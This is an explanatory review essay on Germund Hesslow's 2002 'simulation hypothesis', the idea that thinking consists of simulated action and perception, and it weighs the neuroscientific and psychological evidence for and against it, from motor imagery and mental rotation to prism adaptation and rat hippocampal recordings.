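# Germund Hesslow's "Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception" (2002)

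## The article and the question it answers

*Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002) is a six-page article by Germund Hesslow, a neurophysiologist at Lund University in Sweden, about what the brain does when a person thinks. Hesslow's answer, which he calls the simulation hypothesis, is that thinking consists of simulated interaction with the environment. On this account, someone who works out a chess move without touching the board uses much of the same brain machinery they would use to reach for the piece and see it on its new square.

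The article appeared in June 2002 under the heading "Opinion" in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, a journal of short reviews. It contains no new experiment. Hesslow draws on sixty numbered references, nearly all to other people's work, including brain-imaging studies, timing experiments and reports on patients with brain damage. Most of those researchers were studying narrower questions than the nature of thought. Hesslow offers an interpretation of their findings, to be judged by whether it fits them better than rival interpretations do.

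### A physiologist with philosophical interests

Hesslow came to the subject by an unusual route. In an interview for the Convergent Science Network podcast, he recalled starting out in a mainly Freudian psychology department and looking for something more scientific. He joined a group in Lund that worked on the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps to time and coordinate movement. He found their topic "extremely boring", but joined because their work was so careful. Luckily, Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a neutral signal because something important regularly follows it, turned out to take place partly in the cerebellum. Hesslow went on to spend about 25 years studying one case of it, the conditioned blink of an eye.

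In some of these experiments, he and his colleagues remove the parts of an animal's brain that support cognition and consciousness but leave the cerebellum and brainstem. The animal still learns to blink at the signal, in roughly the usual time. A researcher with that result might understandably wonder how much of thought association alone could explain.

Hesslow has also published in philosophy. PhilArchive's *Results for 'Hesslow Germund'* lists articles on causation from 1976 onwards. Philosophers still discuss his example of the birth control pill, which raises a woman's risk of thrombosis through its chemistry and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. In a 1993 paper he argued that medicine does not need a concept of disease, because although doctors use the word constantly, it does not determine whom they should treat. His 2002 paper makes a similar argument about "images" and "representations",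 terms that researchers commonly use but that he thinks an explanation of thinking can do without.

### The puzzle

According to Hesslow, cognitive scientists had long assumed that perception and movement alone could not explain human behaviour, and that some separate machinery for thinking had to sit between them. By 2002 this assumption fitted poorly with the evidence. Researchers had found that forming a mental image relies heavily on the sensory parts of the brain, and that solving certain kinds of problem mentally, without moving, engages the motor parts. These findings raised the question of why sensory and motor areas become active during thought if thought has machinery of its own.

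Hesslow suggests that thinking is suitably linked sensory and motor activity, and that there is no separate thinking machinery that uses those brain areas when it needs them. He is blunter about his opponents in his lecture slides, *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function* (2012), than in the article. There he labels the standard vocabulary of cognitive science (representations, internal models, stored information) "Homunculus theories in a new guise". A homunculus is a little person inside the head who looks at the pictures and makes the decisions. The old and fair objection is that someone would then have to explain how the little person thinks. The label alone does not establish whether every theory that refers to representations assumes a homunculus.

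Hesslow's second reason for wanting to do without special machinery comes from evolution. The human brain has the same general construction as the brains of other mammals, including rats and cows. Some parts are larger in humans, but Hesslow sees no radically new type of circuit among them. Evolution shaped the shared parts for moving about, finding food and reproducing, so he concludes that thought probably rests on those functions too. He gives a fuller version of the argument in a 2012 review, *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*. There he cites inborn universal grammar as an example of the kind of theory he opposes, and says it is difficult to see how such circuits could arise without large evolutionary leaps. Humans may differ from rats in the speed, precision or storage capacity of their associations, or in what motivates them to learn, but he regards these as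 differences of degree.

The argument gives some reason to try the simple theory first, but it proves less than Hesslow seems to want. Neither paper cites evidence for the argument's main premise, that the human brain contains no new kind of circuit for higher functions, and in the review he grants that the fine wiring varies between species. Similar construction also does not guarantee similar function, as Hesslow knows well from his own field. The cerebellum has a strikingly uniform structure, and in the Convergent Science Network interview he complained that this uniformity had led people to assume that all of it works in the same way, when known biochemical differences between its zones must correspond to some difference in function. A sceptic could argue the same about rat cortex and human cortex. If all mammals share the mechanism, differences of degree must also explain why only humans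 do algebra. Hesslow lists candidate differences but does not explain how any of them would produce that ability.

### Three assumptions and a triangle

The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Hesslow needs all of them:

- **Simulated action:** the brain can produce activity in its motor structures like that of a real action and stop it before any movement occurs.
- **Simulated perception:** the brain can produce activity in its sensory areas like that of real perception, without help from the sense organs.
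- **Anticipation:** learned associations allow a prepared action, whether or not the person carries it out, to produce a simulated perception of its likely result.

Given these assumptions, a simulated result can prompt a further simulated action, and so on, which is how Hesslow gets from isolated moments of imagery to thinking. He rates the evidence for the first two assumptions as quite strong and concedes that the third has less specific support. The 2002 hypothesis is about thinking without qualification, but in his 2012 review Hesslow is a little more careful and writes "thinking, or at least some very important kinds of thinking".

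A rough map of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is enough to follow the evidence. The sensory cortex, which receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin and other sense organs, lies mostly at the back and sides of the brain. The frontal lobes, behind the forehead, organise action in levels. Signals from the sensory cortex travel to the prefrontal cortex at the very front. From there the main flow runs backwards through the premotor areas, which include the supplementary motor area, to the primary motor cortex, the last cortical stage before movement. The cerebellum and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help shape the commands along the way.

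Hesslow often explains the levels with the example of drawing a triangle. Cells in the primary motor cortex issue commands to contract particular muscles, so that the hand grips the pen and the arm moves in a certain direction. Cells somewhat further forward, he said in the Convergent Science Network interview, issue a command to draw a horizontal line. Those further forward still issue a command to draw a triangle, or even a house. Commands from areas closer to the forehead are more global and specify less about muscles.

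On this account, the flow of activity in a simulated action starts at the front of the brain but stops before it drives the primary motor cortex to produce a movement. Hesslow insists that the claim amounts to "nothing more than" this. Because the levels are distinct, a person can simulate drawing a triangle at the global level without simulating each stroke of the pen. This answers the objection that people do not experience their plans as long strings of tiny imagined movements. It also makes the theory harder to test, because the more abstract a command is, the less it resembles what people ordinarily call motor.

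### Older versions of the idea

Hesslow describes the hypothesis as a combination of older ideas from the British empiricist philosophers of the eighteenth century and the associationists who followed them, who held that experiences that occur together become linked, so that one later calls up the other. David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* of 1739, treated ideas as fainter copies of sense impressions, and Hesslow credits him with a hint of the second assumption. By 1890, William James could describe it as the "commonly received idea" that imagination is "only a milder degree of the same process" as perception, though Hesslow remarks that nobody at the time had any real empirical support for it.

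The first assumption owes most to Alexander Bain, a Scottish philosopher and psychologist. In *The Senses and the Intellect*, which Hesslow cites in the 1868 edition, Bain argued against the idea that the brain stores impressions in a separate place. He held that a revived feeling must occupy the same parts as the original feeling. He applied this to action as well, observing that a child can hardly describe what it has been doing without acting it out, and that a person recalling a sentence feels the lips and tongue about to speak it. He concluded that "Thinking is restrained speaking or acting," a line Hesslow quotes in both the article and his lecture slides.

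Behaviourists took up the same idea in the twentieth century. They wanted psychology to study behaviour and its causes without appealing to private mental events. Thinking was a problem for them because a person can think while sitting perfectly still. If thinking is behaviour on a very small scale, the problem goes away. John B. Watson, who founded behaviourism, described thought as largely talking to oneself, with movements of the speech muscles too slight for anyone else to notice. Hesslow remains sympathetic to this tradition and says in the review that his theory could fit within a behaviourist framework.

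Hesslow published his first version of the theory in 1994, in the paper "Will neuroscience explain consciousness?" in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*. The 2002 article refers back to it on two points, silent conversation with oneself and the origin of inner experience. Many of the imaging studies he relies on in 2002 came out after the 1994 paper, so he did not devise the theory to fit their results.

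### The man who could not move

Evidence from curare seemed to decisively refute the behaviourist version. Curare is a plant poison that paralyses by blocking the receptors through which nerves make muscles contract. If thinking consists of small muscle movements, a person under a full dose of curare should be unable to think.

In 1946 the anaesthesiologist Scott Smith had himself paralysed with curare, though not to test behaviourism. Some of his colleagues believed that curare sedated patients as well as paralysing them, and were operating on people who had received it with only local anaesthesia or none. Smith suspected that these patients were awake. The Curious Clinicians podcast episode *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* (2022) gives a timetable of the experiment. At 2:11 p.m. on 10 January his colleagues began infusing him with a purified extract of curare. By 2:20 he could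 not speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he was still signalling correct answers to questions, and he could feel pain. Over the next twenty minutes he lost his remaining voluntary movements and the ability to breathe, and at 2:45 his colleagues put a tube into his windpipe. Six minutes later they gave him the first dose of an antidote. In an interview thirty years later, he still remembered the sense of choking and the wish to take one deep breath.

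Hesslow writes of "subjects" paralysed by curare, but the paper he cites describes an experiment on one person, Smith. The evidence for the minutes of complete paralysis is Smith's own later account. Even so, it is hard to dispute that Smith kept thinking while his muscles were paralysed, which rules out any theory that places thought in the muscles.

The result does not rule out a role for anything upstream of the muscles, because curare acts where the nerve meets the muscle fibre. The prefrontal cortex, the premotor areas, the primary motor cortex and the motor nerves can all go on working. Hesslow's simulated actions stop before that point, so the drug blocks a connection they never use. This is why he can say that psychologists may have rejected Bain's idea too soon. In his slides, he compares covert action to a radio that is switched on with the volume turned down.

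Bain's position is less clear than Hesslow's use of him suggests. In one passage, Bain says that nervous action requires a complete circuit, out to the organs of sense and movement and back. The curare experiment is evidence against thought working this way. A few pages later, he allows that the excitement may pass through "the brain and communicating nerves" even when it is too slight to affect the muscles perceptibly, and only this second passage anticipates Hesslow's 2002 theory.

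If thinking were a series of small movements, the feel of each one could cue the next. If thought instead involves only the central commands, that cue is missing, and something inside the brain has to replace it. Hesslow proposes that simulated perception, called up by anticipation, does this. The curare experiment cannot show that he is right about this, or that motor preparation has any part in thought, because a theorist who thinks that thought has nothing to do with movement would also have expected Smith to stay awake and thinking.

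### What "simulation" means here

Hesslow uses "simulation" in a more literal sense than the ordinary technical one. A simulated action is the early part of the action itself, in the same brain tissue, and the brain needs no separate model of the arm or the world to produce it. In ordinary technical use, a simulation is a model of one thing that runs on another, as when a computer program calculates the path of a storm.

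Philosophers and psychologists also use the term "simulation theory" for an account of how people understand one another. Robert Gordon proposed in 1986 that we do so by imagining ourselves in the other person's situation. Hesslow says explicitly that his idea is different, though he expects the mechanism he describes to be at work when people do this. His theory is about what imagining is, rather than this one use of it, so it would apply even to someone who never thought about other minds.

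## Simulated action and simulated perception

Hesslow's first two assumptions are claims about the brain, so evidence about the brain could refute them. The first, simulated action, would be wrong if the premotor areas were inactive when people imagined moving, or if the activity there was very different from the activity during real movement.

Hesslow makes a strong and a weak claim about simulated perception. The strong claim, in the 2002 article's list of assumptions, is that imagining a perception is "essentially the same as actually perceiving", except that the brain generates the activity itself. Later he makes the weak claim, writing that his hypothesis requires only that activity in sensory cortex can arise from within. Only a complete absence of such activity would refute the weak claim. The strong claim is easier to refute, because any patient who loses the ability to see something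 but can still imagine it, or the reverse, counts against it.

Most of the evidence concerns people who deliberately imagine a movement or a sight, and it could support any of three claims. The weakest is that imagining something activates some of the same parts of the brain as doing or seeing it. A stronger claim is that those parts work by the same mechanism and do the same job in both cases. The strongest is that this activity is necessary for thought, so a person who lost it could not think. Brain scans mostly provide evidence about overlap. Hesslow's hypothesis requires a shared mechanism, and if thinking consists of simulation, it also requires the activity to be necessary, at least for the kinds of thinking he means to explain.

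### Imagined movement

People often take about as long to imagine a simple movement as to make it. Decety and colleagues (1989), in *The timing of mentally represented actions*, showed people a target 5, 10 or 15 metres away and had them walk to it blindfolded or imagine the walk. The participants, whom the researchers had selected as good visual imagers, took almost exactly as long to imagine the walk as to make it. When the participants repeated the task with a 25-kilogram weight on their shoulders, the real walks took no longer than before, but the imagined ones took about 30 percent longer.

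Hesslow cites the matching times for imagined and real walks but omits the finding that carrying a weight lengthened only the imagined ones. If imagining a walk meant running the same motor process and stopping it before the legs moved, the weight should have changed both times or neither. One could reply that a heavier load requires stronger commands, and that people who only imagine the walk mistake the extra effort for extra time. That may be right, but then imagined time is partly a judgement about effort, and matching times are weaker evidence about the underlying process. By 2012 Hesslow thought that such experiments "at best provide suggestive evidence".

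Brain measurements give more direct evidence. In *Distribution of cerebral blood flow in the dominant hemisphere during motor ideation*, Ingvar and Philipson (1977) measured blood flow in the left hemispheres of six patients, four of them neurologically normal. Blood flow rises where brain tissue is active. The patients rested, imagined clenching the right hand rhythmically, or actually clenched it. Imagining the movement raised blood flow most in frontal and temporal areas, while actual clenching raised it around the Rolandic fissure, the groove next to the primary motor cortex.

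Hesslow reads the study as showing that both tasks activated the premotor parts of the frontal lobes, but only real movement activated the primary motor cortex. Ingvar and Philipson emphasised the difference and concluded that the centres for imagining a movement are in a different part of the brain from those that control it. The two readings are compatible, since Hesslow also places the planning of a movement further forward than its execution. Still, the study had only six patients, and their blood flow differed between the two tasks, so it is weak evidence that imagining is an unfinished form of doing. Later PET and functional MRI studies provided much stronger evidence of overlap, because they repeatedly found activity in the premotor and supplementary motor areas during imagined movement. Hesslow's 2012 review adds a study of pianists in whom playing a piece and imagining playing it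 activated the same frontal and parietal areas.

Researchers disagree about whether the primary motor cortex takes part in imagined movement. Fadiga, Craighero and colleagues (1999), in *Corticospinal excitability is specifically modulated by motor imagery*, sent magnetic pulses through the skull into the motor cortex. Each pulse makes a muscle twitch, and the size of the twitch indicates how excitable the pathway from cortex to muscle is. While people imagined bending and straightening joints of the hand and arm, excitability changed in much the same pattern as during real movement. In a second experiment, the left motor cortex became more excitable when people imagined moving either hand, and the right motor cortex only when they imagined moving the left hand.

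The extra readiness could come from outside the primary motor cortex, because other motor areas connect both to it and directly to the spinal cord. Keller and colleagues (2018) compared faster and slower pathways to the muscles and argued that changes specific to the imagined task most likely reflect faint activity in the primary motor cortex. Scanning studies detect such activity in some experiments but not in others. Hesslow wrote in 2002 that it is probably just weaker than in real movement. Weak activity at this last stage is compatible with his theory, since an action that stops there is still unfinished. However, because the theory is compatible with both an active and an inactive primary motor cortex, neither result supports it.

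Hesslow's most vivid evidence that imagining a movement involves holding back a real command comes from a single patient whose parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, was damaged on both sides. When asked only to imagine a hand movement, the patient made the movement without noticing.

The most thorough assessment of this literature is O'Shea and Moran's *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?* (2017). They examine the theory of the French neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who also held that imagined actions are real actions minus the execution. They agree that imagery and execution share many regions, including premotor, supplementary motor and parietal areas, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia. But the networks "are not identical", and within the supplementary motor area, imagery draws more on the front part and execution on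 the rear part. Some prefrontal areas are typically more active when people imagine a movement than when they make it, perhaps because imagining takes extra attention and requires suppressing the movement. If so, an imagined action has components that the real one lacks.

O'Shea and Moran also point out that shared brain regions cannot be used to choose between rival theories of motor imagery, including Rick Grush's, because all of them predict some overlap. Lesions provide better evidence. Injuring the lower parietal lobe or disrupting it magnetically reduces or destroys the ability to imagine movements accurately, and injury there also impairs the coordination of real movements. This is evidence for a shared mechanism, but it concerns the parietal cortex, while the commands Hesslow describes pass through the frontal lobes.

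### Whether motor imagery is motor

Bach, Frank and Kunde (2022), in *Why motor imagery is not really motoric*, accept that motor imagery and action planning overlap, but argue that they do so because planning is itself a kind of imagining. People know remarkably little about how their muscles work, yet they control them well. Following a nineteenth-century idea that William James shared, Bach and colleagues argue that people do this by imagining the effect they want, such as the look or feel of the finished movement, and that learned associations then activate the right muscles. They would rather call motor imagery "effect imagery".

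Bach and colleagues give the example of a person who holds a pendulum and imagines it swinging. The person will usually make it swing, with hand movements too small to notice, although they imagined only the pendulum. Bach and colleagues also cite an experiment on amputees who still felt a missing limb. The researchers asked them either to try to move the phantom limb or to imagine moving it. Although nothing moved in either case, trying produced more activity in the primary motor cortex and the front of the cerebellum, whereas imagining produced more in the parietal and occipital lobes and the back of the cerebellum. The same difference appeared when the amputees moved, or imagined moving, the intact limb on the other side.

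Their view can also explain matching times simply, since people have a lifetime's experience of how long their movements take. *Neurological and behavioral features of locomotor imagery in the blind* lends this some support. Its blind and sighted participants did not differ in how long they took to walk or jog. The sighted participants' imagined times matched their real ones, but the blind participants' imagined times were significantly shorter. It is hard to see why blindness should matter so much if imagined times came straight from the motor system.

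Much of this fits Hesslow's view better than the title of Bach and colleagues' article suggests. His simulated action is the planning part of a movement, so he too would expect imagery to overlap with planning more than with execution. The two accounts do differ on the order of events. Hesslow holds that a simulated action produces a simulated perception of its result, whereas Bach and colleagues hold that the imagined result comes first and that motor activity may then add detail if the person needs it, for instance to get the timing right. Bach and colleagues say they would change their minds if imagined movement showed a regularity that clearly comes from the motor apparatus and that the person has never had the chance to perceive. They knew of no such case.

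### Rotating an object in the mind

The best-known timing experiment on visual imagery is by Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*. They showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings of unfamiliar objects, each made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object in orientations up to 180 degrees apart, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image, so no rotation could make them match. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and made mistakes on only 3.2 percent of trials.

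For matching pairs, the time to answer rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate of mental rotation at roughly 60 degrees per second. At that rate, a pair 120 degrees apart takes 3 seconds, which includes 2 seconds of rotation and the 1 second people needed even without any rotation. The slowest participants took 6 seconds at 180 degrees, so after subtracting the same 1 second, they rotated the object at about 36 degrees per second.

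In mental rotation experiments, participants took no longer to turn an object in depth than to turn its drawing on the page, although a turn in depth changes the drawing in a much more complicated way. They said they imagined a solid object and could turn it equally easily around either axis. Hesslow suggests that they were simulating the action of turning it. EEG and functional MRI studies have since found activity in premotor areas as well as the parietal cortex during mental rotation. He allows, however, that other sensory input sometimes drives the rotation instead.

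Psychologists and philosophers drew larger conclusions from the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it suggested that analogue representations, which vary continuously like the position of a clock's hands, have an important role in thinking. This was awkward for the idea that the mind works like a digital computer. Stephen Kosslyn later claimed that mental images have properties of pictures, a view that Zenon Pylyshyn had attacked in 1973 and kept attacking. Hesslow can stay neutral in this dispute because his claim compares imagining with seeing and makes no assumption about the form of either. Imagining something involves a picture-like pattern in the brain if seeing it does, but need not otherwise. Hesslow also doesn't have to posit a picture in the head or a homunculus to look at it.

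### The remembered square

Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978), in *Unilateral neglect of representational space*, studied two patients with left neglect. After damage to the right side of the brain, usually the parietal lobe, people with this condition fail to notice things on their left, such as food on the left of a plate. Both patients in the study knew the Piazza del Duomo in Milan. According to Psychiatric Times' *Mental representations and unilateral neglect*, the researchers first asked them to imagine looking at the cathedral from across the square. They described what would be on their right and largely left out what would be on their left. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they left out the buildings they had just described and described the ones they had missed, so they had evidently not forgotten them.

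In a follow-up by Bisiach, Capitani and colleagues (1981), *Brain and conscious representation of outside reality*, neglect patients again could not accurately describe the left half of images they recalled. In *The relationship between visuospatial and representational neglect*, Bartolomeo, D'Erme and Gainotti (1994) found neglect of imagined space only in patients who also neglected the visible world, which fits a shared mechanism. However, most patients with right-sided damage who neglected the visible world described imagined scenes normally, which is a problem for the strong claim that imagining and perceiving are essentially the same. Neglect is also a disorder of attention to space rather than a loss of sensory cortex, so it is indirect evidence for an assumption about sensory cortex.

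### Imagery in the visual cortex

Hesslow's main evidence for simulated perception comes from brain scans. He cites studies from the 1990s in which imagining a sight increased activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Results have been mixed. According to *Mental Imagery* (2015), at least 20 studies between 1993 and 2010 looked for activity in the early visual areas during imagery. Many found none above the baseline, and slightly more found some. A meta-analysis of 464 participants, cited in *Vividness of visual imagery questionnaire scores* (2022), supported the view that these areas are involved in imagery.

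Scans alone cannot show whether activity in the visual cortex contributes to imagining. To test this, Kosslyn and colleagues applied repeated magnetic pulses to the primary visual cortex and then gave people a task involving striped patterns. *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex* (2013) reports that the pulses made people worse at both seeing and imagining. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than scans provide, at least for images that depend on fine visual detail.

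The evidence from brain damage is mixed. Hesslow notes that many people with damage to the visual cortex lose the ability to form visual images. But *Vividness of visual imagery questionnaire scores* also describes patients whose imagery suffered after damage to the left temporal lobe, although their primary visual cortex was intact. Another patient, with damage to visual areas beyond the primary one, had serious trouble perceiving things but could still picture them vividly, which the strong version of simulated perception does not predict.

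The evidence for later visual areas is stronger. Hesslow's example is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds both when people see faces and when they imagine them. Damage that includes this area impairs both recognising and imagining faces. He adds that seeing faces, houses and chairs produces slightly different patterns of activity, and that these differences reappear when people imagine them. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) summarises a recent meta-analysis of 46 imaging experiments by Hawes and colleagues. Imagining objects mainly engaged the lower visual pathway on the left, including the fusiform gyrus, while imagining spatial arrangements engaged the upper pathway on both sides.

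Hesslow can accept all this because his theory requires only sensory cortex, not its first stage in particular. The weak version of simulated perception therefore remains plausible. The strong version would need imagery to repeat the whole process of seeing, but imagery often seems to use mainly the later part.

### The cerebellum and the prisms

Hesslow also draws support from the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, two structures that neurologists long associated with movement. The cerebellum becomes active during imagined movement, mental rotation and planning puzzles, and damage to it seems to impair thinking in various ways. The basal ganglia are active in some of the same puzzles, and people with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, perform them poorly or differently. One would expect these structures to be involved in thinking if thought is simulated action and perception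 rather than a process with its own machinery, because the cerebellum receives signals from both frontal and sensory cortex, and simulation would send signals along the same routes.

The argument depends on these structures doing the same job in thought as in movement. The amputee experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since trying to move and imagining movement activated different parts of the cerebellum more strongly. Bach and colleagues also describe the overlap in the cerebellum and basal ganglia as much less robust than in the areas that plan movement. A structure may have several functions, some of which have little to do with movement.

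Hesslow also cited a 1979 experiment by Ronald Finke on how people adapt to a prism that shifts their view sideways. Someone who points at a target through such a prism misses at first, then adapts, a process that researchers believe depends on the cerebellum. When the prism comes off, they miss in the opposite direction for a while, an error called an after-effect. Finke reported that people also adapted when they only imagined making the pointing errors. Hesslow concluded that a simulated sight can provide the cerebellum with the error signal that a real one would.

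Recent results are less encouraging. In *Investigating Internal Models During Motor Imagery Practice* (2024), a thesis experiment with 66 people, real pointing through a prism produced an after-effect of 4.73 degrees, but imagined pointing produced no significant after-effect. Perhaps this is because people who only imagine pointing never see themselves miss. Rowe, Cramer and Boe (2025), in *Even with exposure to errors, motor imagery cannot update internal models*, therefore gave 90 people 20 real trials first. Imagined practice after those trials added nothing measurable. People who imagined pointing 230 times had an after-effect of 2.62 degrees, compared with 2.58 degrees for those who spent the same number of trials on an unrelated task and 3.11 degrees for those who stopped after the 20 real trials.

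Finke's participants imagined the errors themselves, so this does not quite refute him. Other experiments have found after-effects from imagined pointing, though smaller than those from real pointing. But imagery may not always cause these effects. In *Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Proceeds in Absence of Movement Execution* (2023), people's reaching became biased after they saw rotated visual feedback, even in a condition designed to stop them imagining the movement.

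An experiment with a robotic arm support is more favourable to Hesslow. In *Motor imagery enhances performance beyond the imagined action* (Gippert, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 60 people made reaches while the robot pushed their arm sideways. The direction of the push depended on which movement came just before. One group made that earlier movement, another imagined it, and a control group only saw the cue. The control group's reaches remained badly off course. The group that imagined the movement learned to counteract the push, though less well than the group that made it.

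Gippert and colleagues call this "decisive evidence" that imagined and real movements are functionally equivalent, which is hard to reconcile with the weaker learning in the imagery group. The result shows that an imagined movement can replace a real one as the start of a sequence, as Hesslow would predict if imagining a movement is the early part of making it. It also need not conflict with the result of Rowe and colleagues. In the robot experiment, people learned from real errors on a real reach, and the imagined movement was only a cue to which push to expect. In the prism experiment, imagery also had to supply the error, and apparently it could not. The evidence that a simulated action can replace a real one is therefore better than the evidence that a simulated perception can.

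### Thinking without images

None of these experiments shows that thought needs simulation. People with aphantasia, who cannot form visual images at will, are an obvious test. They can think about absent things and describe their minds to researchers. If simulated perception meant visual imagery that a person can experience, Hesslow's theory would be wrong about them.

Hesslow's theory could account for people without visual images in two ways. First, it covers every sense as well as silent speech, so they might simulate sounds or movements instead. Second, he defines simulated perception as activity in sensory cortex, which might occur without the person experiencing it. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) gives the second explanation some support. It describes work by Meng and colleagues, who found traces of imagined content in the primary visual cortex of people with aphantasia,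 though with less sensory information or in an altered form.

People can't report simulation they don't notice, so researchers would have to disrupt the underlying brain activity and see whether thinking fails. Kosslyn did this using magnetic pulses and a task in which people inspected imagined stripes, but such a task favours a theory about images. A fairer test would use a problem that people with aphantasia solve as well as anyone else.

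## Anticipation and the inner world

Hesslow's third assumption, anticipation, is meant to join simulated actions and perceptions into a line of thought. A brain could simulate both without connecting them in this way.

### From one situation to the next

Hesslow describes ordinary behaviour as a repeating cycle, using capital letters for events outside the brain and small letters for activity inside it. A situation, S1, produces sensory activity, s1, which leads the brain to prepare a response, r1. The overt response, R1, changes the situation to S2, and the cycle begins again:

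S1 → s1 → r1 → R1 → S2 → s2 → r2 → R2

For example, someone at a closed fridge (S1) sees it (s1), prepares to pull the door (r1) and pulls it (R1). The fridge is now open, with the milk inside (S2). They see the milk (s2) and prepare to reach for it (r2).

If R1 regularly leads to S2, then inside the brain s2 regularly follows r1, and Hesslow assumes that the brain learns to associate them. After that, preparing to open the door can call up the sight of the milk while the door is still shut. The simulated sight prompts the same preparation as the real one would, which calls up a further sight, s3:

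S1 → s1 → r1 → s2 → r2 → s3 → …

The chain no longer includes R1 and S2, so it can run in someone who is standing still. In his 2012 review, Hesslow specifies that r1 triggers s2 when s1 is also present. This condition matters because the same pull of the arm has a different result at a filing cabinet.

The prepared action can be very general. Someone who imagines going to Paris may picture the Eiffel Tower at once, without simulating the journey. Hesslow calls this crucial because it means that anticipation does not depend on a copy of the final command to the muscles. He also thinks people can recombine what they have learned. He has never flown an aeroplane, but he can imagine flying one by combining his experiences of pulling levers, sitting in front of instrument panels and looking out of aeroplane windows. This explains where the material for a new thought comes from, but not what selects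 the relevant pieces and puts them in a useful order.

In Hesslow's view, the stimuli that trigger ordinary behaviour also trigger simulations, so people's thoughts are always a few steps ahead of events. He expressly rejects the idea that a self runs the simulation. No one has to judge the outcome either, because a simulated perception sets off the emotions that the person has learned to associate with the real one, and these encourage or discourage the action.

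Something must still stop the prepared action from going ahead. Hesslow suggests that the cerebellum might do this through conditioning, in which the simulated sight of something bad would trigger a learned command to stop. That might explain why someone pulls back from a dangerous action, but it doesn't explain how a person can happily plan a holiday in bed without getting up to pack.

### Puzzles and silent speech

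Hesslow's main example of a simulated chain is the Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to study planning. The player rearranges balls in three pouches, with room for one, two and three balls, to match a target pattern, moving one ball at a time and trying to use as few moves as possible. On Hesslow's account, someone solving the puzzle in their head simulates moving a ball, which produces a simulated perception of the new arrangement. That perception prompts another simulated move, and so on until the result looks good or bad.

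Brain scans of people doing the puzzle show activity in premotor areas and in the parietal and occipital cortex. This fits a chain of simulated moves and sights, but it would also fit a separate planning system that used the same areas. It is harder for Hesslow to explain how a planner recovers from a bad sequence of moves, because the planner has to go back and try something else, and an association only leads forwards. With the puzzle in view, a glance at the real balls could restart the chain, but a chess player analysing a game with closed eyes can't look at the board.

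Silent speech works in the same way, with words in place of moves. When someone answers a question aloud, the sound of the question first activates the auditory cortex and then Wernicke's area, which is important for understanding speech. Broca's area then helps to form a reply, and the primary motor cortex drives the muscles that speak it. People also hear themselves talk and can respond to what they have said. Hesslow proposes that a prepared reply can activate the auditory cortex or Wernicke's area directly, so that a person "hears" it without speaking and can then answer it. He adds that people can answer a question before they are conscious of doing so, which suggests to him that unconscious steps can make up an inner conversation.

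### The rat at the junction

Hesslow also applies the idea of anticipation to animals, using an experiment that Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman published in 1949. They let rats explore a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right arm, both containing food. They then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber similar to the left box. Back in the maze, the rats went to the light box, although they had never come to harm by turning left.

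This was a problem for Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", according to which animals repeat actions that have had good consequences and drop those that have had bad ones. Tolman proposed that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. A rat with such a map could work out that the left arm led to a place like the one where it had been shocked.

Hesslow thinks two associations are enough to explain why the rat avoids turning left. While exploring, the rat learns that turning left leads to the sight of a dark box. In the chamber, it learns to fear dark boxes. When it later reaches the junction and starts to prepare a left turn, the preparation calls up the sight of the dark box. This makes the rat anxious, and the anxiety stops the turn. The law of effect can then still hold in a modified form, because consequences select among simulated actions as well as real ones.

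Hesslow also uses anticipation to explain "devaluation" experiments. In a typical experiment, rats learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then repeatedly paired one of the rewards with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats could use the lever and chain again, they avoided the action that had produced that reward, although nobody had punished them for it. Anthony Dickinson and other psychologists took such results as evidence that rats have beliefs about causes and represent their goals. Hesslow's simpler explanation is that preparing the action makes the rat anticipate the reward, which it now finds unpleasant.

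The two explanations are more similar than they seem. If a rat prepares an action, anticipates the result and stops because the result is now unpleasant, it is doing most of what a theorist could mean by representing a goal. Hesslow partly concedes this in his review. He accepts that a set of learned connections could be called an internal model, but avoids the term because he thinks it seems to explain more than it does.

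Hesslow's disagreement with map theorists is more substantial. Someone with a map who knows the way from A to B also knows the way back, whereas associations between actions and results can run in only one direction. Hesslow cites evidence that people can often follow a route one way but not the other. He also cites a study of student nurses who, after two years in a complicated hospital building, could find their way around well but had not formed an overall map of it.

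Chained associations can serve some of the purposes of a map. If movement m1 at place a leads to b, and m2 at b leads to c, an animal that has learned both facts can predict that m1 followed by m2 will take it from a to c. In 1990, Ron Chrisley described a robot that worked this way. The real test of whether an animal has a map would be a shortcut across ground it has never crossed, which it could work out from distances and directions but not from a chain of familiar steps.

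### Recordings from rats

Five years after Hesslow's paper, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported something he did not have when he wrote it, recordings of rats anticipating the paths ahead at a junction. They recorded from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Many of its cells fire when the animal is in a particular place, so researchers can estimate from the firing which location the cells represent. When rats paused to make a decision in a T-shaped maze, the represented location swept ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other.

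This looks much like what Hesslow imagined, though Tolman had the idea before him. According to *The hippocampus and exploration* (2012), Tolman thought that rats looking back and forth at a junction were sampling the outcome of each choice. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) found that rats with hippocampal lesions chose less accurately when the location of the reward kept changing.

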